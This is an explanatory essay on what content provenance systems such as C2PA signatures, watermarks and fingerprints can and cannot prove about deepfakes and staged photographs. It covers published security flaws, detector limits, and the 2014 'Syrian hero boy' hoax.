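# What content provenance can and cannot prove about deepfakes

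## How signed records, watermarks and fingerprints work

Content provenance is the history of a media file: what made it, when, and what changes followed. Provenance systems record that history in a form that others can check. Interest in them grew as generative AI made deepfakes, synthetic or altered media that pass for recordings of real people and events, cheap to produce. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition formed in 2021 from one project led by Adobe and another led by Microsoft and the BBC, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), a guidance sheet from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies abroad.

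Suppose a newsroom receives two files. The first is a phone video that appears to show soldiers firing into a crowd in a square. It carries no mark of any kind, and the government says it is AI-generated. The second is a photograph of the same square, and a checking tool finds a valid signature from a camera. What can a viewer conclude from each?

A viewer can conclude very little from the video's lack of a signature. Many cameras don't sign their files and most websites discard signatures on upload, so genuine and fake footage both often arrive without one. A viewer may conclude from the photograph's signature that the file was signed with a key issued to a certain make of camera and that nobody has changed the signed content since, but not that soldiers stood in that square on that day, doing what the caption describes. Both conclusions are narrow because of how the marks work.

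### Hashes, signatures, certificates and trust lists

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one pixel gives a very different one. Nobody has a practical way to build a second file that gives a chosen string. A hash therefore lets someone detect any alteration without keeping a copy of the original.

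A hash alone proves little, because a forger who alters the file can calculate a new one. A digital signature solves this problem with two numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. An algorithm combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the hash, and nobody can feasibly make a fitting signature without the private key. A successful check shows that the holder of the private key signed this data and that the data has not changed since, but it doesn't show who the holder is.

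A certificate is a small file in which a certification authority declares, under its own signature, that a public key belongs to a named company or product. Secure websites use the same technology. C2PA explains that before an authority issued a certificate for the C2PA website, it checked that the applicant controlled the domain name. But anyone with the right software can set up as an authority, so a checking tool needs a trust list of the authorities whose certificates it accepts. C2PA (2025) added an official trust list to its specification in January 2024 and now runs it through a conformance programme, which holds products and authorities to a set of security requirements. A tool calls a signer "trusted" when the signer's certificate leads back to an authority on the list, a process in which nobody vets the photographer.

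### One photograph through C2PA

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the C2PA standard, the camera's software first assembles a set of assertions, each a single statement about the file. C2PA defines 20 standard assertions and requires two of them. One lists actions, in this case the creation of the picture. The other, called the hard binding, contains a hash of the image. The manufacturer decides most of the rest, including whether to record the place, time and device.

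The software then lists the assertions in a structure called the claim and signs the claim with the camera's private key. The assertions, claim and signature make up the manifest, which C2PA markets to the public as a Content Credential. The manifest is usually embedded in the image file, but it can also be a separate file or be stored on a server. Pixel 10 phones use a new key and certificate for every picture, so that nobody can link two pictures to the same owner by comparing signatures (Google, 2025).

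A camera's clock shows whatever time its owner sets, so it is not reliable evidence of when a picture was taken. A connected device can ask an outside time-stamp authority to sign a confirmation that the file and its manifest existed at a given moment. If the camera has no connection, someone can add the time-stamp later, but only while the camera's certificate is still valid. Without a time-stamp, the manifest stops validating once the certificate expires. A time-stamp added later proves only that the picture already existed by then.

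Back at the newspaper, an editor crops the photograph and brightens it. The new image no longer matches the camera's hash, and the editing program has no access to the camera's key, so the program leaves the old manifest unchanged and writes a second one. Under the current standard, set out in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), the second manifest begins with an "opened" action that points to the camera's version as its parent, and then lists the edits. The program validates the parent, records the result, adds a hash of the new image and signs with its own key. The published file now has two manifests from two signers, each responsible for its own step. If the editor had removed a lamp-post with a generative tool, the action would carry a code for AI-made content, and the manifest could also record which region changed. An editing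 program that does not support the standard adds no manifest, so the chain of signed records breaks at that step.

The picture then goes onto a social platform, which resizes and recompresses it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths remove manifests. A reader who wants the record has to fetch the file from the newspaper's site and open it in a validator.

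Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, break validation into steps. The validator looks for a signed manifest in the file, then checks the signature and whether the signer's certificate leads back to the trust list. Finally, it recalculates the image's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. A mismatch means someone changed the image after signing. A failure at the trust list may mean only that C2PA has not admitted the signer's certificate authority, and the image may be intact.

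Readers see a much shorter version. Google Photos labels an ordinary Pixel 10 picture "Media captured with a camera" and names the company that supplied the information. It is easy to read too much into this label. C2PA promises only that provenance data is well formed, has not been tampered with and comes from a signer on a known list. It makes no judgment about whether the data is true, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that even the tamper check skips some parts of a file.

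### Invisible watermarks

A manifest is stored alongside the picture and is easy to lose. A watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound recording itself, too faint to see or hear.

Watermarking predates generative AI. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, credit Cox and colleagues with the classic version for multimedia, which spreads a pseudo-random sequence across the whole work. Suppose a greyscale image has a million pixels. A secret key generates a million values $w_i$, each +1 or −1, and the encoder shifts the brightness of pixel $i$ up or down to match $w_i$, by one step out of 256, which is too little to notice. To test an image, the detector regenerates the sequence from the key, multiplies each pixel's brightness (measured from the image's average) by its $w_i$, and takes the mean. In an unmarked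 image, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the mean is within about 0.05 of zero most of the time, whereas in a marked image it is near 1. Someone without the key sees only noise. Practical schemes put the pattern into the coarse features of the image, which compression tends to keep.

Current systems learn the watermark pattern through training. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID as a pair of functions, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder $f$ takes an image $x$ and a string of bits $c$, the payload, and returns an almost identical image. The decoder $g$ is trained to recover the payload. Training applies random everyday damage $\tau$, such as cropping or compression, to the marked image and adjusts both functions so that $g(\tau(f(x,c)))$ is as close to $c$ as possible while the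 visible difference between $x$ and $f(x,c)$ stays below a limit. A tighter limit makes the mark harder to see but easier to destroy, and a longer payload also makes it more fragile. To test invisibility, the developers showed outside raters marked or unmarked images and asked them to look for flaws. They accepted a version when raters reported flaws in the two sets at statistically indistinguishable rates. Google applies SynthID in a separate step after an image is generated, so one scheme covers the output of all its models.

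Unlike checking a signature, reading a watermark is a statistical decision. The decoder produces a score, and the operator sets the threshold for counting it as a detection. A lower threshold detects the watermark in more degraded copies but also produces more false alarms. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, DeepMind reported a detection rate of 99.72% under worst-case transformations for SynthID-O, the version it offers to partners. The next-best system reached 83.37%. The threshold was set for 0.1% false alarms, which still means a thousand for every million unmarked images, and the figures come from DeepMind's own tests.

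Other watermarking systems produce far more false positives. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the built-in detectors of TrustMark, an openly available watermark, on images that had never received it, and the detectors reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of them, depending on the variant. They propose a stricter rule for verifiers who already know which payload to expect. The verifier accepts the watermark only if enough decoded bits match that payload, with the threshold set so that random bits would pass at most once in a million tries. For a 100-bit payload, at least 74 bits must match. This rule suits a publisher checking whether a picture is its own better than a reader trying to find out whose picture it is, because the reader has no payload to compare.

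### Fingerprints, and the way back to a lost manifest

A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from the content and compares with codes in a database. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file, so an archive can fingerprint pictures taken decades ago. A fingerprint should hardly change when someone resizes or recompresses the image, whereas changing one pixel completely changes a cryptographic hash. One simple method divides the picture into blocks and writes a 1 for each block brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one. Two codes that differ in only a few bits count as a match. PDQ, a more refined method from Meta, produces a 256-bit code. Newer methods use a neural network to turn the picture into a list of numbers and measure the distance between lists.

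Fingerprint lookups produce more false matches as the database grows, because each lookup compares one picture with everything in it. With a false-match rate of one in ten million per comparison and ten million pictures on file, a lookup produces one false match on average. At that false-match rate, Kazempourradi and colleagues found that the best fingerprint method recognised 75.5% of altered copies, and the best one licensed for commercial use recognised 65.0%. Near-identical photographs in a product catalogue caused most of the false matches. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints cannot support a confident public verdict, and recommend them for investigators who check each candidate match by eye.

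Watermarks and fingerprints can also repair the main weakness of signed records, which is that a picture can lose its manifest, as the photograph on the social platform did. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a recovery scheme by Collomosse and Parsons. Before publication, the newspaper embeds a watermark carrying an identifier in the picture. It also files the manifest, which includes a fingerprint of the picture, in a store that others can query. A reader's tool later decodes the identifier from the platform's copy and fetches the manifest. It then computes a fingerprint $\phi_q$ of the copy and accepts the manifest only if $\|\phi_q - \phi_{\mathrm{ref}}\| \le R$, where $\phi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fingerprint on file and $R$ is a fixed tolerance. Without this check, a forger could copy the watermark onto another picture and attach the newspaper's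 record to it. The NSA sheet calls manifests backed by a watermark and fingerprint in this way Durable Content Credentials.

A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than an attached one, though. It describes the file that the newspaper released, and the platform's recompressed copy no longer has the same hash. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from the three methods. Twenty justified high confidence, and all of those include a matching cryptographic hash. A watermark that leads to a manifest with a non-matching hash is not among them, because the tool cannot distinguish harmless recompression from a deliberate edit. Recovery is also unreliable. When Kazempourradi and colleagues attacked the same images with both watermark and fingerprint in place, at least one of them succeeded on 69% of the copies. The methods can also interfere with each other. Embedding a watermark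 changed one standard fingerprint by more than its match threshold for 62.0% of images, so it is better for a publisher to compute the fingerprint after embedding the watermark.

### Detectors that judge by appearance

Signatures, watermarks and fingerprint databases all depend on somebody having acted in advance. Nobody did so for the video of the soldiers, so a newsroom may be tempted to run it through an AI detector. This is a classifier, a program trained on many real and synthetic files to score how closely a new file resembles each group. Its great advantage is that it doesn't need cooperation from whoever made the video, since a forger won't voluntarily add a mark.

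A signature check tests whether two values match, while a classifier's score is an estimate based on texture, lighting, noise or mouth movement. The score also depends on how closely the new file resembles the training examples. The NSA sheet predicts a permanent contest between detectors and generators as generators improve. Gowal and colleagues say such detectors are generally less reliable than provenance methods, though they made a watermark and so have an interest in the comparison. They are right that even a perfect detector would usually not show which system made a file or who used it.

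Product names blur the difference between detecting a watermark and detecting AI-generated content. Google's SynthID Detector searches for only one watermark, and Rijo reports that its front page carries the warning "This is not a general AI detector". It would return "Watermark not detected" for a video filmed on a phone, and very probably for one generated by a model from a company that doesn't use SynthID.

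### Two jobs, and who uses marks in late 2026

Marks have two purposes. A capture credential certifies that a file came from a camera or microphone, while an AI mark discloses that AI made or changed it. C2PA grew out of the first purpose. Young and colleagues recall that Microsoft's early prototype was meant to show that news reports reached the public without tampering, and that AI disclosure came later. The same manifest format now serves both purposes, and one file can carry both statements, for example when someone retouches a signed photograph with a generative tool.

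Capture credentials have to resist forgery, because an honest photographer wants to keep the credential but a forger may counterfeit one. Camera makers therefore rely on signatures and well-guarded keys. AI marks have to resist removal, because someone who wants to deceive people with an AI-generated file already holds it and wants the mark gone, so AI companies have added watermarks to their signed records.

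Leica was the first camera maker to offer signing, with the M11-P in October 2023, and Nikon and Canon have followed. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* signs still images but, as of December 2026, not video. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that the system recently opened to individual photographers. Google's Pixel 10 signs every photograph taken in its own camera app, and 9to5Google reports that video signing is coming to the Pixel 8 and later models. In September 2026, Apple announced a signing mode for the iPhone 18 Pro that uses Apple's own signature instead of C2PA's, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

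AI companies have moved faster on disclosure. By May 2026 Google had put SynthID into more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio. OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to images since 2024. It added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). In October Google opened the SynthID Detector to anyone who signs in. It covers media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Apple's models are to join "soon" (Romero, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, 2026). Since December 2 the EU's requirement to mark synthetic media has also applied to generative systems that were on the market before August.

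Platforms and the tools that read provenance marks lag behind. Google has built checks into Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, and people make about a million verification requests a day. In May 2026, heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* reported that Instagram planned to add provenance metadata to camera recordings. It also reported that users still had to upload a file to one company's tool after another, because many tools read only their own maker's marks. C2PA counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates early in 2026, but The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that much of the synthetic imagery in circulation comes from tools whose makers have little incentive to mark anything.

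## What a valid signature establishes about a file

The newsroom's second file, the photograph of the square, came with a valid signature from a camera. An editor who wants to print it as evidence that soldiers fired on a crowd needs seven things to be true, and a valid signature establishes only some of them. They are ordered from facts about the file to facts about the event.

| Step | Claim | What supports it |
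|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has changed the file since signing | A hash, for the parts of the file that it covers |
| 2 | A given key signed it | A digital signature and a certificate |
| 3 | The assertions in the manifest are accurate | Trust in the signer |
| 4 | A camera recorded this light | Trust in the camera's hardware and software |
| 5 | The camera faced the scene itself and not a picture of it | A depth check in some cameras, otherwise evidence from outside the file |
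| 6 | Nobody staged the event | Evidence from outside the file |
| 7 | The caption is right | Evidence from outside the file |

Cryptography supports the first two steps. From the third step on, a viewer relies on people and machines, and the signature only shows which ones.

C2PA declines to judge whether provenance data is true, and it wrote in its 2025 answers to critics that Content Credentials are not a "cure-all for misinformation". *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) calls C2PA a declarative system, meaning that it records what a signer declares. If a signer records Cairo as the location of a picture taken in Rome, the manifest still validates. The same limit applies in consumer products. Google Messages now displays Content Credentials, but Sood (2026) points out in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that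 the app doesn't show whether a picture is real or fake.

### Whether anyone has changed the file

The first step has the strongest mathematics behind it, but its weakness is that the hash can leave out parts of the file. A manifest usually sits inside the image file and contains the hash, so the hash can't cover the manifest's own bytes. C2PA therefore lets a signer declare an exclusion range, a part of the file that the hash skips, and signers can put other data in that range too.

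*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* examines the consequences of this and other design choices. Enis Golaszewski of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), wrote it with ten co-authors, and they call it the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. One of them works at the NSA. Another, Neal Krawetz, runs a photo-forensics service and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021, according to a UMBC talk notice (2026). The team studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance programme. They also used formal methods to search systematically through possible runs of the core protocols for any in which honest parties end up with different beliefs about what happened.

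The team found only two security guarantees in the C2PA specification. A conforming validator can detect tampering with the manifest, and it can detect changes to the media file outside the exclusion range. They added three goals that they consider essential for any such system. The camera and validator should agree on the time-stamp, two validators with the same rules and trust lists should reach the same result, and a validator should detect a change to any bit of the file. They concluded that C2PA met none of the five. The failures on the first two are more serious because the specification guarantees only those.

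Location data is the clearest example of the problem with exclusion ranges. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the GPS position in one, which lets people remove it later for privacy. The researchers changed the position in a photograph from that phone without altering the picture, and a conforming validator, Proofmode Verify, displayed the false location without reporting the change. For the photograph of the square, a false location could do more damage than a retouched face, because it would change which city the soldiers appeared to be firing in.

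### Which key signed it, and when

A camera's certificate identifies a product, not the photographer. A manifest can include a separate assertion about a person's identity. C2PA no longer defines how to express identity in a manifest, so the assertion's reliability depends on which outside standard its creator chose.

A valid signature also does not prove that the date shown is the original one. A camera signs its claim, producing a signature $\sigma$. A time-stamp authority then signs a statement that it saw the hash of $\sigma$ at time $t$. The camera's signature protects the picture and the authority's signature protects $\sigma$, but nothing the camera signed refers to the time-stamp. Somebody can therefore replace the time-stamp with one from a later time $t'$. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* demonstrates this with an image whose new date appears in validators without any hint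 that it may not be the original.

If the authority is honest, both time-stamps are true, but only in the sense that the signed file existed at those times. A reader may mistake the displayed date for the date the picture was made. A government that wanted to discredit a photograph of a shooting could make it look as though nobody had signed it until a week later. A forger would usually prefer an earlier date. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, October 2026) includes an altered picture of winning lottery numbers that still validated with a trusted time-stamp from hours before the draw.

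Genuine files can also fail validation, so a failed check does not prove that anyone tampered with the file. One image from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA pilot validated in January 2025 but no longer did a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA said in an earlier version of its specification that manifests "can be validated indefinitely", even after the signer's credentials expired or were revoked. It no longer promises this for manifests without a time-stamp.

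### Whether the assertions are accurate

An assertion is a statement that the signer, or someone else who wants it attributed to them, chooses to make. A publisher can sign a picture from its archive decades after the event and attach whatever history it believes to be true. Someone else can strip the manifest from a file and re-sign it with different assertions. In both cases, the new manifest validates as long as the signer's certificate leads back to the trust list.

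Young and colleagues looked for the conditions under which a validator could establish more than this. They began with the most favourable case they could construct, in which Microsoft generates and signs a picture on its own servers, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint, all linked to one manifest. They then listed what a checking tool might find after various attacks and errors. The manifest check has three possible results (the hash matches, the hash doesn't match, or there is no manifest), and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each. That gives 75 combinations, of which the study finds that 60 can occur.

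The 60 cases are theoretical combinations, and some are far more common than others, so the twenty high-confidence results among them don't imply a success rate of one third. Those twenty reduce to two situations. Either the manifest attached to the file validates and its hash matches, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. In the first situation the tool doesn't need the watermark or the fingerprint, so their various results add combinations but no evidence. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable mark of any kind until more cameras and programs adopt C2PA.

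"High confidence" here means only that the file is the one the signer signed and that the assertions are the ones the signer supplied. This takes a viewer to the second step of the ladder. The study adds that the assertions are accurate only where Microsoft is the signer and both generation and signing took place online, in its own secured environment. The extra assurance comes from Microsoft's control over the machines, and outside readers have to trust the company's account of that control.

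Few news photographs start out in a data centre, so the security of personal computers, phones and cameras matters. The owner of a personal computer can usually replace or modify any program on it, including one that writes manifests. Phones are better protected, because Android and iOS shield apps from one another and from the owner, and can report to an outside server whether an app is running unmodified. Expensive cameras may have secure chips that cheap ones lack. Young and colleagues conclude that high confidence isn't feasible for a conventional camera working offline, which is what a photographer is likely to be using where the authorities have cut the internet. They conclude that makers need to build in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of the hardware that runs sensitive code.

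### Whether a camera recorded the light

The assertion "captured with a camera" matters more to a viewer than the other assertions in a file because it is supposed to rule out a generated picture. Apple advertises its new signing mode as a way to "verify exactly what the camera sensor saw" (quoted in Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). Gregory welcomes the feature. Gregory's organisation, WITNESS, began building tools for trustworthy capture some fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing real footage from Syria as false. Apple's promise holds only if nothing except data from the sensor can reach the signing software.

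A valid signature does not guarantee that the camera that signed a picture also took it. In August 2025, Nikon released an update that brought signing to the Z6III, the first Nikon camera to support its authenticity service. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the photographer Adam Horshack had got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which can combine a new shot with an image already on the memory card. Horshack supplied an image from a second camera without the signing function and took the new shot with the lens cap on, so the Z6III recorded only darkness. The combined image had a genuine signature and a matching hash, and it passed the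 online verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes Content Credentials.

Horshack later made the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, as described in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon had suspended the service by then, but a camera that already held a certificate could keep signing until its owner next synchronised it with Nikon's cloud. Nikon therefore announced that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the service.

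That was the right response, but it also hurt honest photographers. Nikon told owners that the credentials on their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. A signature from those weeks cannot be used to tell a real photograph from a forged one, so the credentials on both had to be invalidated.

Revocation also works only if validators check for it. Horshack found that the available tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When he forced the check, his forgeries failed validation. He thought Nikon had done everything it could and asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to change the default.

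*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* traces this behaviour to the C2PA specification, which makes revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. When a validator does check, the specification allows only an online query about the certificate and forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates. Months after Nikon revoked the certificate of Horshack's camera, the researchers tried his AI image in two conforming validators. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. In other tests, validators gave conflicting results about whether AI had generated an image. The researchers think unchecked revocation is enough on its own to defeat all five of their security goals, because a validator that accepts a compromised key accepts whatever the attacker signs with it.

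Phones have the better defences. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's camera app had reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance programme then defined. But in August 2026, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated image in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that validated as an unedited photograph from that app.

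Microsoft's researchers had anticipated such forgeries in January. In one of their scenarios, an attacker generates a picture, strips its manifest and watermark, and signs it with a certificate stolen from a device, claiming that a camera captured it. If somebody has reported the theft and the validator's list of trusted signers is up to date, the tool withholds the result or warns that security is low. Otherwise, a tool built to show only high-confidence results presents the synthetic picture as a photograph. This defence works only after somebody discovers the theft, and a fake picture of a massacre can cause harm within an afternoon. The study also covers the reverse attack, in which an attacker makes an authentic picture look synthetic.

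None of this makes a capture credential worthless. Horshack and Buchanan set out to expose flaws, and their results show that forgery is possible without showing how often anyone attempts it. How much a valid credential should move a viewer depends on how much more often genuine photographs have one than forgeries do:

$$\frac{P(\text{captured}\mid\text{valid})}{P(\text{forged}\mid\text{valid})}=\frac{P(\text{valid}\mid\text{captured})}{P(\text{valid}\mid\text{forged})}\times\frac{P(\text{captured})}{P(\text{forged})}$$

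Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five genuine photographs reaching a newsroom has a valid credential from a certain camera model, and that only one in 10,000 forgeries does. A valid credential then multiplies the odds that a camera took the picture by 2,000. If a flaw becomes public and one in 50 forgeries now has a valid credential, the multiplier drops to 10, but the validator still displays the same message. An editor therefore needs to know which device signed the picture and what researchers have since discovered about it. The calculation also covers only whether a camera took the picture, so a signed photograph of actors counts as genuine.

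### How C2PA has responded

C2PA published its answers to critics in September 2025, before Golaszewski's study appeared, but they address several of the same complaints. Some critics had objected to its use of ordinary certificates, and C2PA replied that the same technology has secured websites and signed PDF files for decades. Golaszewski's team also regards the cryptography itself as well tested, and objects instead to how the specification combines its components.

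C2PA recommends that the signing device fetch its certificate's revocation status and store it in the manifest, or that someone add the status later if the device is offline. This catches a certificate that an authority has already revoked, but it wouldn't catch Horshack's early forgeries, because he made them before the camera's certificate was revoked. Only a validator that checks the status again after the revocation can detect those.

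If a camera or validator departs from the specification, C2PA treats that as a fault in the product, and it set up the conformance programme to deal with such faults. Makers sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that their product complies. C2PA says the programme allows third-party testing. According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, certification in practice rests largely on what makers report about themselves, nobody examines the source code, and validators have no security requirements to meet. The Nikon image supports this criticism, because two certified validators returned opposite results for it, and testing products against a shared set of known forgeries would have exposed the difference. C2PA acknowledged that it had not requested any independent review of its specifications, though it pointed to two public reviews by government bodies.

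C2PA has partly addressed these weaknesses with security levels, which record inside the certificate how well protected the signing product was when the authority issued the certificate. Young and colleagues report that since version 2.3 of the specification, the conformance programme has defined and enforced these levels, so a validator can now distinguish a well-protected signer from a poorly protected one. But C2PA had not settled how tools should show the difference to the public, and they warn that each platform may handle it in its own way. Buchanan's forgery is a reminder that a high level describes a product's defences and cannot certify an individual picture.

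Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes Golaszewski's team suggested. Version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Until C2PA acts on those, the team advises against relying on it for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. This advice is sound for a newsroom that would print a picture because of its signature, but too strict for one that treats the signature as a lead, since an editor can learn from even an imperfect record which camera, program or publisher to ask about.

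### Faults that engineers can repair, and the limit they cannot

Nearly every failure in the first four steps has a known remedy. A camera could sign the location with the rest of the data, and an additional signature could cover its later removal. A time-stamped assertion inside the signed data would tie the date to the picture. Validators could check for revoked certificates by default, using methods that protect privacy, and independent auditors could test whether different tools agree. Makers could move the signing of a photograph into secure hardware and restrict what reaches it. Attackers will keep finding flaws in particular devices, so no one can be certain that a camera recorded the light, but engineers can increase confidence that it did.

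If they did all of this perfectly, a valid result would establish that light had fallen on the sensor of a certain make of camera by a certain time, and that nobody had altered the record since. The light could still have come from a screen. Buchanan expects Apple's control over hardware and software to give it a significant advantage, and suspects that the easiest attacks would then be optical, such as taking pictures of screens. Sony already offers a check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a display.

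A scene staged with actors would also pass a depth check, because actors are three-dimensional. So would a photograph of real soldiers on a training exercise, which somebody could later post, still signed and unaltered, with a caption about a massacre. Stronger keys and better chips make no difference in either case, because the camera measures light and has no data on why the people in front of it are there.

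## Why a signed photograph can show a staged event

Photographers staged scenes long before AI could generate them, and a camera that signs its photographs doesn't prevent staging. An editor who doubts the photograph of the square has to consider several kinds of deception, because evidence that rules out one often doesn't rule out the others.

### Staging and related deceptions

A staged event is a scene that somebody arranges for the camera and presents as if it had happened without arrangement. In a posed picture, such as a wedding portrait, people openly hold still or follow directions. In a re-enactment, such as a televised crime reconstruction, people repeat for the camera something that happened earlier. Neither deceives anyone until somebody misdescribes it. Whether a scene is staged therefore depends partly on what people tell the viewer, so the same file can be an honest re-enactment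 on a documentary-maker's website and a staged event on a stranger's social media account.

Provoked scenes are harder to classify. Suppose a group throws bottles at soldiers until they charge, while a friend waits to film the charge. The soldiers follow no script and the injuries are real, but the charge would not have happened without the plan to film it. The viewer sees a genuine event but gets a false idea of what caused it.

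Recapture means photographing or filming a screen or print, so that a real camera records an existing image. Selective framing leaves out something that would change the meaning of what remains. A false caption attaches the wrong place, date, people or explanation to an unaltered picture. The newsroom's photograph could involve any of these, and each invalidates a particular step in the ladder of claims.

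| Deception | What the camera faced | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recapture | A screen showing a generated picture of the shooting | 5 (the camera faced the scene itself) |
| Staging | Actors in uniform firing blanks at extras | 6 (nobody staged the event) |
| Provocation | Real soldiers charging people who had attacked them for the camera | 6, in part |
| Selective framing | Real soldiers firing, with the gunmen who fired first out of shot | 7 (the caption is right) |
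| False caption | Real soldiers firing, in another city or another year | 7 |

False captions are common and easy to write. According to WITNESS's *Will the Syrian Hero Boy Make Us Question Everything We See?* (2014), people uploaded several versions of one clip that year as footage from Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela. A news outlet also received photographs that supposedly showed the missing students of Ayotzinapa in Mexico, but a reverse image search revealed that the pictures were old.

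### The indistinguishability argument

A short argument shows why better signing cannot rule out staging.

1. What a camera signs depends only on the sensor data, the state of the device and the time.
2. Whether a scene is staged depends on people's intentions and arrangements, which are not among those things.
3. A staged scene and an unstaged one can produce the same data.

Therefore no check on those data can always tell a staged scene from an unstaged one.

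If a camera signs the same data for a staged scene as for an unstaged one, any procedure that uses only that data to answer "staged" or "unstaged" must give the same answer for both. It will therefore be wrong about one of them. This applies to a C2PA validator, an AI detector trained on every known hoax, and a forensic expert who has only the file.

The first premise describes how signing works. A camera that also signs depth, location or sound still signs only what it measures, although the extra data in $D$ makes it harder to build a staged scene that matches.

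Staging often leaves visible traces that end up in the file, such as an extra glancing at the lens or blood that is the wrong colour. The second premise is consistent with this, because such traces come from bad staging, and a director who notices them can shoot the scene again.

The third premise is the most open to doubt. It is never literally true, since two photographs of the same wall differ in their noise, but the argument works with a weaker version. Suppose half the pictures that reach a checker are staged. The best possible procedure then gives the right answer with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of staged and unstaged pictures. It is 0 when staged and unstaged scenes produce every kind of picture equally often, and 1 when they never produce the same picture. With $\delta = 0.1$, the best procedure is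 right 55% of the time. So a hoaxer only needs to produce the kind of picture that real events produce, not duplicate a real event.

How small $\delta$ can get depends on what the picture shows. Two competent people can stage an assault in an alley in ten minutes and make it look real. But nobody can flood several square kilometres of housing for a photograph, so if the camera faced the scene, the flood was real. A signature that excluded recapture would therefore be strong evidence of a flood, although a false caption could still misidentify which flood the picture shows.

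The shooting in the square falls between these cases. A hoaxer would need uniforms, blank rounds and a few dozen extras. A tight frame lowers the cost because only the people in it have to look right, while a wide shot of thousands of people and a well-known building raises it. An editor assessing a signed photograph can usefully ask how much the scene would have cost to stage and who could have paid for it.

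The odds calculation for forged captures gives a very different result when applied to staging. The multiplier is now the share of unstaged pictures that have a valid credential, divided by the share of staged ones that do. A forger has to defeat the camera to get its signature, but someone who stages a scene can get one by photographing it normally. If hoaxers and witnesses use the same cameras, the multiplier is 1 and the signature carries no information about staging. If one in five unstaged pictures has a credential, because witnesses use whatever phone they have, but hoaxers plan ahead and always choose a signing camera, the multiplier falls to 0.2. These figures are invented, and they are no reason to distrust signed pictures in general. But because the multiplier can be 1 or lower, an editor shouldn't count a signature as even weak evidence that a scene was unstaged.

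### The "Syrian hero boy"

In November 2014 a video titled "SYRIAN HERO BOY rescue girl in shootout" spread on YouTube. A boy runs through sniper fire, falls as if hit, then gets up and leads a girl out from behind a burned-out car while onlookers shout. The Norwegian director Lars Klevberg filmed it in Malta from a script, with professional child actors and Syrian refugees who volunteered to react in the background, according to The Independent's *Footage of Syrian boy 'braving sniper fire' to rescue girl was faked*. The production had more than $40,000 in funding, and Human Rights Watch (2014) names the Norwegian Film Institute and Arts Council Norway as the sources. Klevberg told the BBC that the crew wanted to "make a video that claims to be real" (quoted in Noema's *Filmmakers Admit To Staging Video Of Brave Syrian Boy*) and to see how the media would respond.

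The first upload attracted little notice. The crew then reposted the clip with the word "hero" in the title, according to Arab News' *‘Hero boy’ video promoted by Syria’s Shaam Network a ‘sham’*. It spread through the Shaam Network, a reputable aggregator of Syrian citizen video, and passed five million views. Several Western outlets first reported it as authentic, according to Vice News. The Telegraph suggested that the incident happened in Yabroud, near the Lebanese border, and wrote that experts had no reason to doubt it. A Human Rights Watch writer had found the clip consistent with Syrians' daily experience.

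The third premise predicts these reactions. The crew imitated the shaky, noisy footage that was coming out of Syria every day rather than any particular rescue. They did it well enough to convince people who knew that footage.

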